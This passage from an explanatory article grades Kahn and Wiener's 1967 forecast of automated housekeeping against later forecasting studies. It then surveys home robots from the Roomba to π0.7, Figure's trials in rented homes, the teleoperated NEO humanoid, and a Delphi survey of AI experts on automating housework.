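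Muehlhauser gives three reasons for caution about any verdict on the list. First, many items are ambiguous. Second, Kahn and Wiener's intentions are uncertain. In a related essay, Kahn listed aims such as stretching the imagination and left out forecasting, but later in the essay he wrote that many important aspects of the future are predictable. Third, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were, so it is hard to tell which forecasts took any insight. Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for item 25, for example, if nearly everyone in 1967 expected more machines in the home.

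### Comparisons with other forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) gives a rough idea of a normal success rate. It compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did about as well as anyone else. Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent is unremarkable by that standard. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so item 25 is harder to get right if it means a significant change in household work than if it means only more machines.

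The other comparison, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), was done for Open Philanthropy and includes Kahn and Wiener's own book. Mullins took forecasts from 16 documents and determined whether and when 435 of them came true. A forecast succeeded if the event happened no further from the predicted date, before or after, than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, the event had to happen between roughly 1990 and 2010.

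Kahn and Wiener's book had 12 successes out of 32 forecasts, or 37.5 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for all the documents together and about 18 per cent (11 out of 61) for Gordon and Helmer's RAND study. The 32 forecasts include statements about population and life expectancy, so 37.5 per cent is not a grade for the hundred-item list.

According to Mullins, a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, averaged over forecasts of 1 to 36 years, but longer forecasts are easier to hit by luck because their margins are wider. Under the study's formula, a 33-year forecast has a window of 1 + (2 × 0.3 × 33) = 20.8 years. Mullins assumes that the event could happen in any of 59 years, so the chance of a lucky hit is 20.8 ÷ 59, or 35 per cent. Kahn and Wiener's success rate of 37.5 per cent is well above the 21 per cent average but barely above the chance for a 33-year forecast.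 The calculation is somewhat unfair to them because it assumes that every predicted event eventually happens, and many never do.

Kahn and Wiener predicted that senility would decline before 2000. Mullins's researchers classified this forecast as fully realized but recorded it as a failure because they dated the decline to 1988, two years too early for the date window. They classified a RAND forecast of "many menial robot services" and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 as "somewhat realized" and also recorded it as a failure. To grade the RAND forecast, they had to invent their own definition of a high-IQ machine.

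The RAND panel expected household robots between 1980 and 1996. The researchers' evidence on this forecast includes a survey of cleaning robots from 2000, in which Fiorini and Prassler reported that useful results were still scarce for both technical and economic reasons.

Under Mullins's rules, item 25 would get a different kind of verdict from Albright's. The rules split an either-or forecast in two, so reviewers would grade automated housekeeping and more mechanized housekeeping separately. The forecast of automated housekeeping would almost certainly fail. The forecast of more mechanized housekeeping would pass, unless the reviewers decided that it had come true before 1990 and failed it for being early. Splitting the item at least avoids giving a single grade to two different outcomes.

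### The problem of vague wording

Better scoring rules are of limited help when a forecast does not specify what would count as success. In a later discussion of long-range forecasting, Open Philanthropy notes that vague wording can make a forecast difficult or impossible to judge. One of its examples, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, is specific enough to check against fuel statistics.

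Fred Iklé's essay "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?" begins on page 733 of the same issue of *Daedalus* as the original list. Whether item 25 can be evaluated depends on details that Kahn and Wiener left out. They could have forecast that half of American homes would have a machine that cleaned the floors unattended, or that the average household would spend ten fewer hours a week on housework. Reviewers could have checked either forecast against surveys without first deciding what it meant.

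## Household robots from 2001 to 2026

Albright's judges could grade an item "Not Yet" if it might still happen. Since 2000, the automated half of item 25 has partly happened. Robots now vacuum floors in millions of homes and mow a smaller number of lawns, with little human attention. As of late 2026, no robot on sale can reliably do the rest of the housework by itself. In company tests, robots have tidied rooms, made beds and folded towels in unfamiliar homes, but they still fail often.

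### Robot vacuums and mowers

Electrolux began selling the first mass-market robot vacuum, the Trilobite, in 2001. The American company iRobot followed in 2002 with the Roomba, which cost about $200, far less than the Trilobite. The early Roomba had no map. It moved in spirals, followed walls and changed direction when it bumped into something. It covered most of a room by crossing it many times, but it could clean one patch repeatedly and miss another.

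Newer robots build a map as they move. They estimate their position from how far their wheels have turned, then correct both the estimate and the map by comparing the map with what a laser or camera detects. Neato introduced a laser-guided vacuum in 2010, and iRobot added camera-based mapping to the Roomba in 2015. A robot with a map can clean in straight rows, recharge and continue where it stopped, or clean a single room on request.

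Vacuuming is largely automated in homes that have a robot vacuum, because most of the remaining work is looking after the machine. Owners still have to pick up cables and socks, cut hair out of the brushes and free the robot when it gets stuck. Many docks now empty the robot's dustbin, but someone has to change the dock's bag and, if the robot also mops, refill the water.

Early robot mowers turned at random inside a boundary wire that the owner laid around the lawn. Many recent ones navigate by satellite or camera, but people still trim the edges. Robot mowers arguably count towards the home maintenance part of item 25.

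The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, reported sales of more than 17 million floor-cleaning robots in 2020. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, put the combined market for cleaning and mowing robots at $10 billion and said it should double in five years. Despite the market's growth, iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 with a plan for its Chinese manufacturer, Picea, to take it over.

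### Why other chores are harder than floors

A robot vacuum mainly has to move around, and small errors rarely matter. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Tidying, laundry and repairs all involve handling objects, so they leave less room for error.

Homes are difficult places for robots to work because every home is different and changes from day to day, whereas a factory can arrange its equipment around a robot and leave it there. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, adds that furniture leaves only narrow paths and that many actions need both hands.

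Cloth is particularly hard for robots to handle because it has no fixed shape. According to Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, a towel has no single correct place to grip, and it can bunch up or fall if a finger slips slightly. Dishes keep their shape but can break, and Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* notes that the racks leave only centimetres of room for error.

Most chores also take many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step chore only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 82 per cent of the time. Robots do better when they can retry a failed grasp, but retrying does not help after they drop and break a glass. If a robot broke even one glass a month, its owner might stay to watch it, and the chore would no longer be automated.

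Repairs also require tools and involve faults that differ every time. The closest task that Rivière and Denain assessed was assembling flat-pack furniture. The best robot could position one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. They also rated six household tasks in February 2026. A rating of "validated in lab" means robots had shown most of the necessary skills in controlled settings with reasonable reliability.

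| Task | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | No commercial use for the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot removes the bag from its bin and closes it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and no tests on new plants |
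| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Only fragments of the task |

Robots' success at folding laundry depended heavily on the item. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, 99 per cent of them acceptably. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reported 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. Robots were two to ten times slower than people at most household tasks, which matters less if the owner can do something else in the meantime.

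### How a model controls a robot

Much of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, is a well-documented example. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a robot with two arms on a wheeled base, which the model controls as follows:

1. A person gives an instruction, such as "clean the bedroom". The model receives it along with images from the robot's cameras and the positions of its joints.
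2. The model writes a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. A smaller part of the model, the "action expert", converts that step and the images into about one second of movement. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into 50 successive targets for the arms, grippers, body and wheels.
4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, 50 times a second.
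5. The cameras supply new images, and the model chooses what to do next.

The model therefore splits one problem into two:

P(step, movement | view, instruction) = P(step | view, instruction) × P(movement | view, step)

The last term does not contain the original instruction, so if the model selects the wrong step, the action expert cannot detect the error and will try to carry out that step.

Engineers collect demonstrations instead of programming the movements, then adjust the model until it gives the demonstrated movements a high probability in the same situation. The training data for π0.5 included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

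The web data helped the robot identify objects it had not handled before. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports 94 per cent success at moving unfamiliar types of object into a drawer, compared with 74 per cent for a version trained without web data.

### Company tests in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, taking about two to five minutes per task. Black and colleagues report that it succeeded consistently, but their scores, each averaged over ten trials, included partial credit. Putting half the dishes in the sink, for example, earned about 50 per cent.

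In more controlled tests in mock-up rooms, the success rate on cleaning tasks was 83 per cent, again averaged over individual steps rather than whole chores. At that rate, a robot that could not retry any step would finish a chore of five independent steps 39 per cent of the time.

After training in 104 locations, the model did about as well in unfamiliar mock-up rooms as a version trained on data from those rooms. Many of the remaining failures were basic. The robot could not manage some drawer handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

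Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π0.6 and then, in April 2026, π0.7. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) added generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which give the robot details that words leave out, such as how to grasp a handle. They also labelled the training examples for speed, quality and mistakes, so that the model could learn from failed attempts without copying them.

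Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, on sequences of three to six instructions, and reported that it did significantly better than π0.5. It could also fold laundry and replace a trash bag without extra training for those tasks. For some new jobs, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person had to talk the robot through the steps first.

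The strongest whole-chore result of 2026 comes from Figure. In September the company tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had practised the three chores elsewhere, but the homes and the test objects were new to it. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, describes what counted as success:

- **Tidying a living room.** The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys.
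- **Folding a towel.** It had to fold the towel completely and place it in a basket.
- **Making a bed.** It had to move the pillows and the corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet.

Trials received no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that a version not first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded only 9 per cent of the time.

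Figure's 56 per cent is the share of chores finished, so it is more impressive than it looks beside Physical Intelligence's 83 per cent. But a robot that fails at 44 per cent of its chores needs someone to check its work. Figure also chose the tasks and ran the trials itself, and the chores did not include cooking, washing up or any repairs.

### Tests by other groups

Results from outside tests are more mixed. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compared π0.5 with two other systems on a real robot, with five trials per task. π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when the instruction named the object and where to put it. It failed all 20 trials that required general knowledge to identify the object, and all 20 that required applying a rule, such as choosing the smallest object. For example, it could usually put an aubergine on a plate when the instruction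 named the aubergine, but not when the instruction described it as an ingredient of ratatouille.

The researchers' system passed every trial in these three groups, and they had an interest in choosing tasks that showed its advantages. Still, the weakness matters because household requests are often indirect. Physical Intelligence also worked on it. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 was better than earlier models at requests such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup".

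General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots as well. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only its notes and code for the test, which used ten new scenes per task with different rooms and lighting. The new scenes test whether a model can apply what it learned to unfamiliar settings, but a simulation cannot show how often a real robot would break a glass.

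Improvement has also sped up. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracked five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of models designed for robots.

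Robots remain slow, however, and most of the real-robot tasks are still unsolved. Playground projects that if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task. That would be remarkable technically, but one chore a day at that price would cost more than $4,000 a year.

### Humanoids for sale

The best-known general-purpose robot offered to households is NEO, a soft-covered humanoid about 1.68 metres tall from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Adjusted for inflation, the purchase price is far less than the $25,000 Edward Fredkin proposed in 1975. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO should reach American homes late that year and that human operators would control it at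 first.

It is not clear how many customers have a NEO yet. On 9 October 2026, Mchunu's personal blog post *1X NEO Review (2026)* still described the robot as available for pre-order. Later that month, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, reported that it was already on sale but was controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

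It is also unclear how much NEO can do unaided. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports that 1X plans to have AI handle some tasks and remote operators the rest, while the robots collect data that should make them more capable. It also cites Wired's finding that engineers had programmed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements in a demonstration of its new hands. The hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can manage everyday chores.

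A remotely controlled NEO fits item 55, on machines "slaved" to humans, better than it fits the automated half of item 25, because a person still does the work from somewhere else. Teleoperation could save the owner as much time as automation, but with some loss of privacy.

Other developers are further from selling to households. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000. Physical Intelligence supplies models rather than household robots. In October 2026 it began offering its latest models to robot developers, as it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

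### What experts expected

Between September 2020 and June 2021, shortly before these advances, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much domestic work machines could take over (*The future(s) of unpaid work*, 2023). They used the Delphi method, as Gordon and Helmer had in the 1960s. A few experts first helped define 17 tasks. All 65 then estimated what percentage of the time people currently spent on each task could be automated in five and ten years. After seeing the group's answers and written explanations of the highest and lowest estimates, 57 revised their own.

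The average estimate was 27 per cent within five years and 39 per cent within ten. The table gives the twelve housework tasks.

| Task | Within 5 years (%) | Within 10 years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45 | 59 |
| Other shopping | 39 | 50 |
| Using services | 37 | 52 |
| Household cleaning | 34 | 46 |
| Dish washing | 33 | 47 |
| Cooking | 32 | 46 |
| Ironing and folding | 31 | 44 |
| Laundry | 29 | 43 |
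| Gardening | 27 | 40 |
| Household and car maintenance | 25 | 36 |
| Making and mending clothes | 22 | 29 |
| Pet care | 21 | 32 |

The other five tasks were care work, with ten-year estimates ranging from 21 per cent for physical childcare to 40 per cent for teaching a child. Leaving out care, pets, shopping and services gives eight tasks that roughly match item 25. The estimates for these eight average 29 per cent within five years and 41 per cent within ten.

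Averaged over all the tasks, individual experts' ten-year estimates ranged from 9 to 72 per cent. British experts gave higher estimates than Japanese experts (42 against 36 per cent), and people in corporate research and start-ups gave lower estimates than academics or business people. The sample was not random, so these differences may not hold for AI experts in general.

The five-year estimates reached their target dates between September 2025 and June 2026. They were much too high as a description of ordinary homes, where robots did almost no cooking, folding or repairs. The experts had been told to judge only what was technically possible, but many found it hard to ignore cost and whether people would want the machines.

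By that technical standard, the estimate for ironing and folding looks reasonable, because robots could already fold basic clothes, though slowly. The estimate for cooking looks too high. As of February 2026, no general-purpose robot had made a complete pasta dish or a salad, let alone saved people a third of the time they spend in the kitchen.

The ten-year estimates run to 2030 or 2031. They now seem quite achievable for folding and tidying, given how quickly robots have improved in 2026. Household maintenance is less certain, because robots have barely begun to attempt repairs.
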